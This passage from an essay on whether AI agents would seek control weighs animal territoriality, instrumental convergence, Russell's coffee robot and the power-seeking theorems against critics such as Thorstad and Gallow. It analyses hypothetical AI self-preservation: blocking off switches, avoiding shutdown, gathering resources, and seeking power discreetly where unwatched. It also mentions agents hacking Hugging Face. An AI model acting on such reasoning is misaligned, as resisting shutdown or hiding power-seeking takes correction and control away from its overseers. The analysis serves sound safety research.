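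If animals meet at random, two Doves share in 64 percent of encounters, a Hawk takes everything from a Dove in 32 percent, and two Hawks fight in 4 percent. The model assumes neither kindness nor a lust for power, although an observer of this mostly peaceful population might conclude that most of its members were kind and a few had a lust for power. The average payoff is 0.8, lower than the 1 that everyone would get by always sharing, but a population of sharers can't last because any one of them would gain by turning Hawk.

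The stable share of Hawks is the value of the resource divided by the harm from an injury, as long as the harm is greater. Restraint disappears if the resource is valuable enough. If the resource were worth 12 and the harm were still 10, two fighting Hawks would each get 1 on average. An animal that gave way to a Hawk would get nothing, so everyone would do better to fight.

Restraint can also become complete. Suppose animals fight when they were at the resource first and give way when they weren't. If each is first half the time, each gets 1 on average and none are hurt. A Hawk among them would win 2 when it was first but average −4 when it was second, for an average of −1. A Dove would get 0.5. Both do worse than the animals that follow the rule, so the rule is stable. It resembles respect for property, but it requires only that both animals can tell who came first.

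Peaceful behaviour in a solitary animal doesn't show that it lacks reasons to seek control, since it may just be avoiding fights that could hurt it. A competitor can also hold back without a social instinct. But anyone relying on this kind of restraint in an AI has to keep conflict risky for it, because a competitor that expected to win unharmed would have no reason to give way.

Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003), in *Resource defense in a group-foraging context*, point out that the game and the simpler threshold theory, resource defence theory, make strikingly different predictions about how aggression in groups changes with food and crowding. Resource defence theory typically predicts that aggression rises and then falls. The doves on Barbados fitted this only in part. At clumped food, their aggression peaked at about five competitors and then declined, but rose again when there were more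 than twelve. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that the doves first tried to hold the whole patch, gave up as the crowd grew, and then began fighting for seed within the crowd. If so, the most crowded doves were aggressive without controlling the patch.

### Can defence evolve among peaceful animals?

The Hawk-Dove game begins with two animals that have already met over something they both want. In exploitative competition, animals need not meet, because they compete only by eating food that others then lack. Hinsch, Pen and Komdeur (2012), in *Evolution of defense against depletion of local food resources*, simulated exploitative competition to find out whether it could make peaceful animals aggressive.

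The simulated animals moved around a square world containing 50,000 items of food, and new items replaced the ones they ate. Those that collected the most energy tended to leave the most offspring. All of them started out peaceful, but small random mutations could make their descendants more willing to attack. An animal that won a contest drove its rival away but got no food directly.

Defence evolved only under some conditions. In the basic version, it evolved when food was in patches but not when food was spread evenly. An animal that lost a contest in a patch could end up outside it with nothing to eat, so winning was worthwhile. When losers could choose how far to run, they ran only a short way and stayed where the winner could still detect them. Winning therefore brought little benefit, and aggression in patches disappeared. In another version, animals could take distance into account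 and attack only rivals near enough to eat much of their food. Defence then evolved even where food was spread evenly.

In a version of the model where animals could choose whether to start a conflict, they seldom did so when fights caused little harm, because their victims would fight back. When fights were very harmful, they started conflicts with close neighbours more often, because most victims backed down. Making fights more harmful can therefore increase threats while reducing actual fighting.

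Hinsch and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on seemingly minor details, such as who decides first. This undermines any simple claim that competition is enough. Competition for the same food produced defence in some versions and peace in others, and a good deal depended on how much control over the food a winner gained.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Behavioural ecologists therefore expect an agent to tend to exclude others when their use of a resource leaves it worse off, when it gains more than it loses by keeping them out, and when selection or learning steers its behaviour towards what benefits it. This is a narrower claim than that scarcity breeds conflict. Without the second condition, agents can compete intensely without seeking control. After studying sunbirds, Gill turned to long-billed hermits in Costa Rica, hummingbirds that visit scattered flowers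 along a regular route. He told Sridhar that he wanted to explore the extreme opposite of territoriality. The hermits compete for nectar by drinking it rather than guarding it.

Group life is not one of the conditions. Sells and Mitchell (2020) note in *The economics of territory selection* that many territories belong to a single animal or a breeding pair, and that group territories are relatively uncommon. This is a serious difficulty for LeCun if he means that only animals living in groups try to control what others can do. It is less serious if he means dominance in the strict sense, which involves a lasting relation between particular individuals. Boyden's hummingbird excluded bees from its flowers but had no such relation with any bee.

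Exclusion can turn into dominance, though. Oldfield and colleagues explain that when space is limited and losers can't leave, a territory holder may live with subordinates, sometimes in a linear hierarchy. On this account, the hierarchy comes from competition for the resource and the losers' inability to leave. LeCun treats the drive to dominate as a product of hierarchy in certain social species, but the drive may also be partly a cause of hierarchy.

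Social motives may still play a part. Oldfield and colleagues link territorial behaviour in many male vertebrates to brain circuits that use the hormone vasopressin or a close relative of it. They think these circuits probably help animals learn about and remember other individuals. A territorial animal may therefore be more social in its psychology than its solitary life suggests, though remembering a neighbour isn't the same as craving status. The territorial doves on Barbados drive away their own kind but often feed peacefully beside grackles, cowbirds and other birds that eat the same food. Perhaps those species take too much effort to chase or eat too little to matter. Or perhaps the doves have a motive directed specifically at other doves, which the economic account alone wouldn't lead us to expect.

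Brown himself accepted that aggression could continue after a food shortage had ended. If a pair needs a territory to breed, an aggressive bird that takes more space than it needs can stop others from breeding, so its offspring will make up more of the next generation. Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* (1988) describes an exception that breeding may also explain. In Colorado in 1986, hummingbirds were rare and nectar was extremely plentiful, yet territories were larger than usual, apparently because the males were trying to improve their chances of finding a mate. Such motives come from competition to leave descendants, which an AI need not have been through.

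Some birds adjust their defence of food to what they find, so the behaviour is not entirely a fixed instinct that a machine would lack. Rufous hummingbirds set up feeding territories at stops on their migration. When Lynn Carpenter and colleagues covered half the flowers in a territory with cloth, the owner enlarged it. The researchers also weighed the birds by replacing their usual perches with ones mounted on scales, and found that the birds made their territories larger or smaller by trial and error until they were gaining as much weight per day as possible. A bird may inherit its readiness to chase intruders, but how much space it controls depends on what it has learned about the returns.

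If the inequality does apply to artificial agents, the effort and gains of defending a resource could be very different from a hummingbird's. A bird has to chase away each intruder separately, and more keep arriving, while a program that changes a password shuts out every other user at once and needs almost no further effort to keep them out. An artificial agent may also have no upper threshold for defense. A bird stops defending nectar when there is more than it can use, but an agent whose goal always benefits from more computing power or money never reaches that point.

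## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to seek control

Ecologists explain the exclusion of rivals by what those rivals would otherwise take. Another argument starts from the agent's own goal and applies even without rivals. In an early version of it, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody explicitly counteracts these tendencies, which he called drives.

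Omohundro's example, from a talk he gave in March 2008 and later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that plays chess. If the robot chooses whatever leads to the most chess, it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play once unplugged. It will also try to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Omohundro compares it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

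Omohundro does use competition to help explain why such systems would pursue their goals consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles, wasting time and energy. Competitors in markets or in nature profit from such mistakes, which pushes agents to correct them, but only the ones competitors currently exploit. Omohundro expects a system that can examine and rewrite itself to look for all its weaknesses, including those no competitor has found. So competition can make an agent more rational, but a self-improving agent could become more rational without it.

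Bostrom put the thesis more generally in 2012, arguing that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers such as Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow treat the inference from useful to likely to be pursued as a separate step that needs its own defence. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He allows exceptions. A program that can copy itself has less reason to protect any one copy, and intelligence can take more resources than its benefits justify. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

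This argument does not rely on the fact that humans seek power, as Carlsmith (2022) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Replying that humans got their love of power from evolution therefore does not by itself answer it. Carlsmith does see a stronger version of that reply, which is that nobody designed humans not to seek power, but engineers can try to design AIs that way, and this may turn out not to be so hard.

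### Would an agent with no rivals stop at enough?

Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence could have reason to gather resources even without a social world. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, for instance as faster computers, backup systems or defences against accidents. People gather far more than they need to live, and he attributes much of this to social concerns such as status, mates and influence. But he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to conclude that a superintelligence without competitors would want only enough computing power to run its own mind.

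He also expects resources to become easier to get. A machine that could build a self-copying space probe would have to build only the first one, because the probes would then make more of themselves. Even resources of very little use would then be worth collecting.

An agent with a modest goal may still have a reason to seek control. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. LeCun has remarked that a coffee robot loses its interest in self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee, but the robot might keep some of that interest if it is never quite certain that it has delivered it.

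As Bostrom himself says, the example works only if the agent loses almost nothing by checking. Suppose success is worth 1 and another test would raise the agent's confidence from 99.99 to 99.999 percent. The test is worth 0.00009, so an agent that loses 0.0001 by running it will stop checking. LeCun's remark is therefore roughly right for an agent that has a modest goal and loses even slightly by continuing.

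### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's example of a coffee robot lets us put numbers on the argument. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else is worth anything, and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. The robot can block the switch, but the time, energy and risk involved lower its payoff by c, measured in the same units as the coffee.

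| | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.99 |
| Block the switch | 1 − c |

The robot does better by blocking the switch whenever c is below 0.01. More generally, if the task is worth R and the chance of a switch-off is p, the robot blocks when

c < pR

Russell said that the robot would press its button however small the chance of a switch-off. That is true in his model because the robot loses nothing by pressing it. If pressing it meant any fixed loss, some chances would be too small to justify it. But the same formula shows why larger tasks are more worrying. If R is 1,000 and p is still 1 percent, the robot will accept any loss below 10.

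Brown's condition for defending a territory, E − S > D, has the same form. Here E is 1, the value of an undisturbed errand; S is 0.99, the value of an errand during which somebody else can reach the switch; and D is c. Unlike a competitor for territory, the person at the switch might interfere but isn't after the coffee.

Zador objects that attacking people invites retaliation, which amounts to saying that c is large. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of provoking somebody to destroy the robot before the coffee arrives, attacking gives the robot a 0.95 chance of delivering the coffee, compared with 0.99 if it does nothing. Zador thinks killing seems an obvious plan to us because humans so often resort to it.

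In the 2019 debate, Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. He compared this to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. In the model as Russell had defined it, switching off the human is still the best plan. Zador had offered a robot that nobody can ever switch off as the peaceful alternative, but Russell said this was one of the things he wants to avoid. The model supports his concern, because if shielding the switch reduces the robot's reward by only 0.001, the robot gets 0.999, which is more than it gets by attacking or doing nothing.

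How often real machines would have a reason to take control depends on the values of p, R and c, which Russell's model can't provide. Zador gives good reasons to think that c is high for violence, but fewer to think that it is high for quieter ways of staying in control.

### Would a robot that understands the request behave this way?

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a blog post written in response to the debate, objects that Russell's example treats two very different robots as one. The first is something like a vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, for which "switch off the human" is just a button to press. It could hurt someone, but only in the way factory machinery can. The second is a general-purpose servant that understands the words "fetch the coffee". Without special programming, it works out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and that a photograph of coffee won't do. The post asks why a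 machine that gets all this right would then conclude that killing someone on the way is fine. Perhaps the understanding that makes a machine generally useful also provides some of the safeguards.

One commenter replied that such a servant's real goal would be something like satisfying requests, and that its good behaviour over coffee is little evidence of how far it would go for that larger goal. Another conceded that the argument applies only to a farsighted agent whose picture of the world is accurate enough to include the off switch. This excludes the vacuum cleaner, which has no plan that an off switch could interrupt.

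*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot is unsure what its human wants and treats the human's use of the switch as evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the human wants coffee, worth 1, and a 10 percent chance that coffee would do harm, worth −1. If it disables the switch and makes coffee, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it leaves the switch alone and the human uses it only when coffee would do harm, the expected value is 0.9. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain about the goal, or if the human uses the switch too erratically. "Almost any goal" in the thesis therefore means almost any goal that the agent takes as fixed and known.

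### How to measure control over the future

Russell's robot has one goal, and a reader could fairly suspect that he picked it to make his point. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what happens across all possible goals. They cite LeCun and Zador's essay as an example of the opposing suspicion that worries about power-seeking come from treating machines as if they were human.

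They work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the kind of model Russell had in mind. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In the coffee example, the states might be "on the way", "delivered" and "switched off", with a reward of 1 for "delivered" and 0 for the others. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward on average.

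Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now is worth γᵗ times its full value. This gives even Russell's free button a downside. If pressing it takes one step, the coffee arrives one step later and is worth only γ times as much. With a 1 percent chance of a switch-off, the robot presses the button only if γ is above 0.99. A less patient robot, with a lower γ, would go straight to the coffee.

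Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They treat each possible reward function as a goal and measure how well an agent could do, on average, from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state the agent is in, and R is a reward function drawn at random from some range of possible ones. V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect under R if it starts in s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over the reward functions in the range. The factor at the front converts a total into a reward per step. An agent that earned r at every later step would collect a discounted total of rγ / (1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ gives r again.

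Suppose every state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A state the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent always gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If the agent can choose between staying where it is and moving permanently to a neighbouring state, POWER rises to 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. If it can visit the neighbouring state but has to come straight back, POWER lies between these two values, because the agent can collect a neighbour's higher reward only every other step. In this case, POWER falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

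### Why most goals favour staying on

A small example shows how this leads to a preference for survival. A robot has to choose between accepting shutdown and staying on. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. If it stays on, it can move in one step to the kitchen, the office or the garden and remain there. As before, each of the four outcomes gets an independent reward between 0 and 1.

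Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four. A robot that is on can pick the best of three rewards. The chance that all three are below some number x is x³, so the highest averages 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Staying on therefore gives the robot a POWER of 0.75, compared with 0.5 if it is off. The robot needs no survival instinct for this difference to arise, because staying on lets it choose among three outcomes instead of leaving it with one.

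Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most reward functions" when it holds for at least half of the ways of relabelling which states get which rewards, ignoring ties. Real goals aren't drawn at random, and this definition doesn't require them to be. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these, and one of the three rooms gets it in the other 18. The counts would be the same for any other four different numbers.

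They prove two main results, the first of which concerns keeping options open. Suppose an agent can take either of two actions, and everything it could do after the first has a counterpart among the things it could do after the second. Then, under certain conditions on how the states connect, the second action is optimal for most reward functions and tends to lead to states with more POWER. This holds at every discount rate, but few environments have such an exact correspondence. In one of their examples, a robot in a room with a vase tends to avoid breaking the vase immediately because doing so would leave it with fewer options. The tendency to keep options open can therefore also make a machine careful.

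The second result covers many more environments but only one kind of agent, which cares solely about its average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, which can be a single state or a loop it repeats forever. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions lead it towards larger sets of these end points. Most goals would therefore not keep a robot on any particular spot on the floor forever, but it could still cross that spot on its way elsewhere. It can't pass through shutdown in the same way, because it can't leave, so most goals give it a reason to avoid shutdown altogether. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions give the agent a reason to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

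These results are not a tautology, because acting optimally doesn't always mean seeking POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can take a short road to two possible end points, or a detour from which it can reach those two and a third. With uniform rewards, the detour gives more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But for two-thirds of reward functions, the best end point is one of the two on the short road, so the agent has no reason to take the detour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That seems plausible, since such power would include almost any option an agent could want.

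POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Turner and colleagues point out that, by their formula, you have the power to win the lottery, since some ticket would win. They therefore define a second version for agents with limited knowledge. In their example, an agent can reach five final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. By the same reasoning, the robot in the earlier example would gain nothing on average from staying on if it wandered into a room at random. An agent can gain control just by learning, which is close to what Bostrom says about better reasoning.

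### What changes when agents are trained

Real agents don't follow optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a weaker property, retargetability, is enough to make agents tend to seek power. Suppose Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If a set of rewards makes him choose death, swapping the rewards for death and the cherry makes him choose the cherry, and swapping those for death and the apple makes him choose the apple. So for each set of rewards that leads to death, two lead to survival. With n such swaps, at least n times as many sets of rewards favour survival as favour death.

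This covers a wide variety of decision rules, including one that ignores the rewards and picks an outcome at random. It doesn't cover a rule that always picks death, since changing the rewards wouldn't alter its choice. The random rule shows how little "tending to seek power" can mean in these theorems. It survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and it would be odd to say it acts to gain control of anything. The word "seek" fits better when the agent selects outcomes for their consequences.

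Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods make agents more retargetable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, an older method called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards would not have made it leave. Suppose a better method trains an agent that can reach a few more rooms but stays in the first because the key there is worth more than a sword further on. Swapping the two values would send that agent out for the sword. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought it safe to train agents on tasks because no agent could yet learn the long series of actions needed to keep itself running against its designers' wishes, but that protection weakens as agents improve.

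They also warn in a footnote that a trained agent may not have the reward as its goal, and may instead pursue something else that earned rewards during training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, build their theorem around this possibility. They define the training-compatible goal set as every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal.

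Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earned rewards for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and getting to the end fit this training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in a new situation where it can choose shutdown and can't reach any state it knows from training. Rewards for the new states made no difference during training, so rearranging them gives a goal that still fits the training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can return to again and again makes staying on better. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on. With three states that is three-quarters, as in the example with the rooms, and with 99 states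 it is 99 percent.

The agent must also be patient enough. A place where it can stay forever but that takes ten steps longer to reach than shutdown counts only if γ is above roughly 0.84. As γ approaches 1, more distant places count and n goes up.

This theorem also depends heavily on two other assumptions. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it go on collecting that reward forever. Rewards also can't be negative. Together, these assumptions make shutdown unattractive from the beginning. If every step carried a negative reward, the agent might prefer to be shut down as soon as possible.

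Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training selects one of the compatible goals at random, and that the new situation has no connection with the old ones. The latter assumption is the most open to doubt, because engineers could include shutdowns in the training, and even where they don't, an agent may carry over habits from similar situations. The theorem is best read as describing what to expect where training gives no guidance. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask others to relax them.

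### One agent and no rivals

All these theorems are about a single agent. Anything else that acts in its world, such as a ghost in Pac-Man or a person who can switch the agent off, is represented only by fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the model, that person can't bargain or learn, and has no goals, so they can't want the same things as the agent. An agent that blocks the switch takes a decision away from the person, but the theorems don't include that loss.

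The theorems therefore support a preference for keeping options open, which an agent could have without social drives or other agents around. They don't show that an agent would keep others from having options. Two robots could both stay on and be free to use the kitchen, the office and the garden without making either worse off. Excluding the other robot becomes worthwhile only if one robot's use of a room spoils it for the other, and a model with one agent can't represent that.

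Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Bostrom, also cautious, writes that trying to expand could be a waste of effort for an agent that arrives after its competitors have secured everything within reach. If an agent doesn't know whether it has powerful rivals, he thinks its instrumental reasons depend on strategic considerations that nobody fully understands.

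## The view that useful power need not be pursued

Power might help with almost any goal, and an agent might still not go after it. Thorstad builds his case against instrumental convergence on this gap. Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help agents to what agents are likely to do, and Thorstad thinks that a catastrophe would require something stronger still. He separates three claims:

1. Certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its goals, for many goals and in many situations.
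2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. J. Dmitri Gallow gives a different example of something useful that a person won't pursue in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but Gallow won't try to become one because it would take too much time and would probably fail.

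The coffee robot blocks its off switch when it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. Gallow passes up the billions because making them would take too much time, while Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he counts harm to others as a loss. A machine that could make a fortune in an afternoon would lack Gallow's reason for holding back, but it could still have Thorstad's. Gallow warns against assuming that a more intelligent agent loses less by pursuing power, since what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants, and we don't know what it wants. This seems too cautious about time, because a machine that needs an hour for something that takes a person ten years gives up less time, however much it minds losing an hour.

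The step to the third claim concerns how far agents will go in pursuing power. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail and partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

### How misaligned would an agent have to be?

People who defend the third claim often argue that engineers will build misaligned agents, meaning ones with goals humans wouldn't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, for example, is misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous agent would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care about something else so strongly that it outweighed their loss.

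Training does sometimes produce the wrong goals. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train on more varied material. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and told it that a quick cure was its only aim. The model rejected the plan because of the needless harm.

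In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad calls the general difficulty the wise fool problem. In many arguments, the agent is clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. This resembles the objection that a robot able to work out whose coffee is meant should also know not to kill anyone on the way.

GPT-4o's answer shows that it could tell what was wrong with the plan, but the answer is weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a difficult task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why people object to hacking. Thorstad accepts that an agent might understand moral reasons without acting on them, but he wants an argument that it would ignore them badly enough to disempower humanity.

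### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering others

The power-seeking theorems were meant to provide a firmer argument. Thorstad first objects that they prove the wrong thing. Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. This would help explain why people couldn't turn off an agent that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an agent would try. Under the theorems' definition of power, an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales is seeking power, so showing that an agent seeks power in this sense doesn't show that it would try to take over either. The claim that agents would gather resources at the expense of others is only a conjecture.

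Defenders can answer that an agent which blocks its off switch is already seeking control, whether or not it wants anything else from anyone. People who find the switch blocked might then cut the power, so an agent determined to keep running would also need some control over the power supply. How much control it seeks depends on how hard people try to shut it down and on what it loses by resisting them.

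In a theorem that deals directly with resources, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divide the universe into regions and let an agent move resources between them. As Thorstad explains, their agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain one if the resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. People living in a drained region would lose what they depend on, even though the agent had no interest in them. But this is a worry only if the agent doesn't care about the region, or cares less about it than about what it could do elsewhere. Thorstad's complaint therefore holds against the claim of catastrophe, but it has less force against the more modest claim that many agents would have a reason to keep control of their own off switch.

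### Dreamland

Thorstad also thinks a simple technical fix would probably remove the threat. He suggests replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where an agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Engineers could make each state correspond to a harmless activity inside the machine, such as counting sheep.

The robot can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. If a Dreamland of 97 states replaces shutdown, there are 100 possible end points, and with random rewards the best one is in Dreamland 97% of the time. The reasoning that implied most goals favour staying on now implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

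Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers can remove the threat by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the dreams alike because it would see that they are much the same. Dreamland then counts as one outcome again, and the robot prefers to stay on three times in four. But defenders who say this concede that we can't infer what an agent will prefer from the number of states unless we know which differences between them it cares about.

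Defenders can make some use of both answers. An agent that left to count sheep in Dreamland would be useless, so its designers would give it goals that depend on the outside world, such as delivering coffee or making money. For goals like these, every state in Dreamland is as bad as shutdown, which is a good reason to expect a useful agent to avoid both. But this reason depends on what people want machines for, whereas the theorems were supposed to apply without much knowledge of an agent's goals. Thorstad's example therefore weakens the counting argument more than it weakens the underlying worry about control-seeking.

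### What relabelled goals say about a real agent

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has and doesn't consider the relabelled versions of them that the theorems count.

Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady at a crossing. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives somebody who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad came close to being that person. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. The four numbers can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. This is the same three-quarters majority that favours staying on over shutdown. Nobody would conclude that three-quarters of people who meet old ladies at crossings commit crimes, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make a crime more likely.

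The best reply is that the theorems are about how agents are produced, and the later versions by Turner and Tadepalli and by Krakovna and Kramar cover trained agents. If training leaves many goals open, and most of those goals favour staying on, it would take some luck to produce an agent that accepts shutdown. Thorstad's upbringing settled how he treats old ladies, but an agent's training may not have settled how it responds to an off switch it has never encountered.

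How much training settles is an empirical question that counting can't answer. Factories reliably produce working cars even though most ways of putting the parts together wouldn't make one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

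Training could also encourage power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that power-seeking often produces useful results, which trainers reward. If trainers punish it whenever they see it, they may reward agents that seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely. This is a better argument than the counting argument because it gives a reason to expect particular goals from a particular process. It also doesn't depend on social drives, since the agent only has to learn what earns rewards.

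### Other agents as a source of options

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires might be random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would be more likely to make. He finds that she would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Only the bias towards keeping her desires is on Bostrom's list, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require even that.

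Gallow describes a game that shows the bias towards later choices. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day nine times in ten.

Gallow gives several reasons to doubt that Sia would want to get rid of people, even though they might otherwise cut her choices short. Other agents tend to force decisions on us, so a future without people might hold fewer choices for her. A plan to eliminate them would also depend on how they fought back, which is hard to predict, and she is biased against leaving things to chance. Finally, preferring more choices is not the same as preferring to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and that each time she survives she gets the same choice again. If she picks a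 complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably pull the trigger, because most of the available plans begin that way and her random desires include no particular dislike of death.

Even where a bias favours harming people, it may be too slight to make harm likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

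Gallow's point that people are a source of choices is a good answer to the fear that an AI would exterminate them, but a weaker answer to the fear that it would control them. A farmer who needs cattle still decides where they go and what they eat. A choice that somebody forces on us may also be unwelcome. A mugger makes the victim choose between handing over a wallet and getting hurt, and takes away the better option of walking home with the wallet.

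A commenter on an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, posted as *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that he compares the wrong things. Gallow proves that, for any two complete plans, random desires are equally likely to favour either. The commenter asks us to imagine an agent with a million steps to change the world. It can make a million small changes, or spend the first step on better technology and then make 999,999 changes, each ten times as large. Any given plan of one type is as likely to beat a given plan of the other type as to lose to it. But the plans with better technology can change the world much more, so for most goals the best plan could well begin with technology.

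Gallow had said in the same exchange that he didn't know which bias would be stronger in such a case. More plans begin with a step that opens up further choices, but those plans also leave more to chance. The commenter then specified that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and has the same number of actions either way, which removes both biases. Even then, technology helps the agent. This seems a good defence of Bostrom's claims about technology and resources when these take little time to acquire. It isn't evidence about what the agent would do to others, because the agent in the example is alone.

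### When options can be ranked by power

Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He treats power as the ability to affect how likely various outcomes are, and considers an agent about whose goals we know almost nothing. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, and we can't rule out any set of preferences, except that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. It always chooses whatever has the best expected result by its own lights. Tarsney then compares two positions the agent could move to, A and B, using four definitions of what it means for A to give more power:

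| A gives more power than B if | Chance that the agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A allows everything that B allows, and more | Above 50% |
| Whatever odds B allows, A allows slightly better ones, whichever outcomes the agent prefers | 100% |
| A allows a copy of everything that B allows, with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least 50% |
| A allows such a copy and goes beyond it in every direction | Above 50% |

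Survival roughly fits the definition in the top row. An agent that survives and does nothing gets about the same odds as one that has been destroyed, but it also has other options. Money, energy and computing power come closer to the definition in the row below, because they can improve the odds of almost anything. When power fits this second definition, the agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain it. So Tarsney thinks Bostrom and Omohundro were right about something important.

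But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then these definitions may not say which position has more power. Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. His proof uses two positions. One lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the rest equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Suppose there are four outcomes. An easy-to-please agent values three of them at 1 and the other at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and the others at 0. Their expected results are:

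| | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Can favour one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Can bring about any outcome for certain | 1 | 1 |
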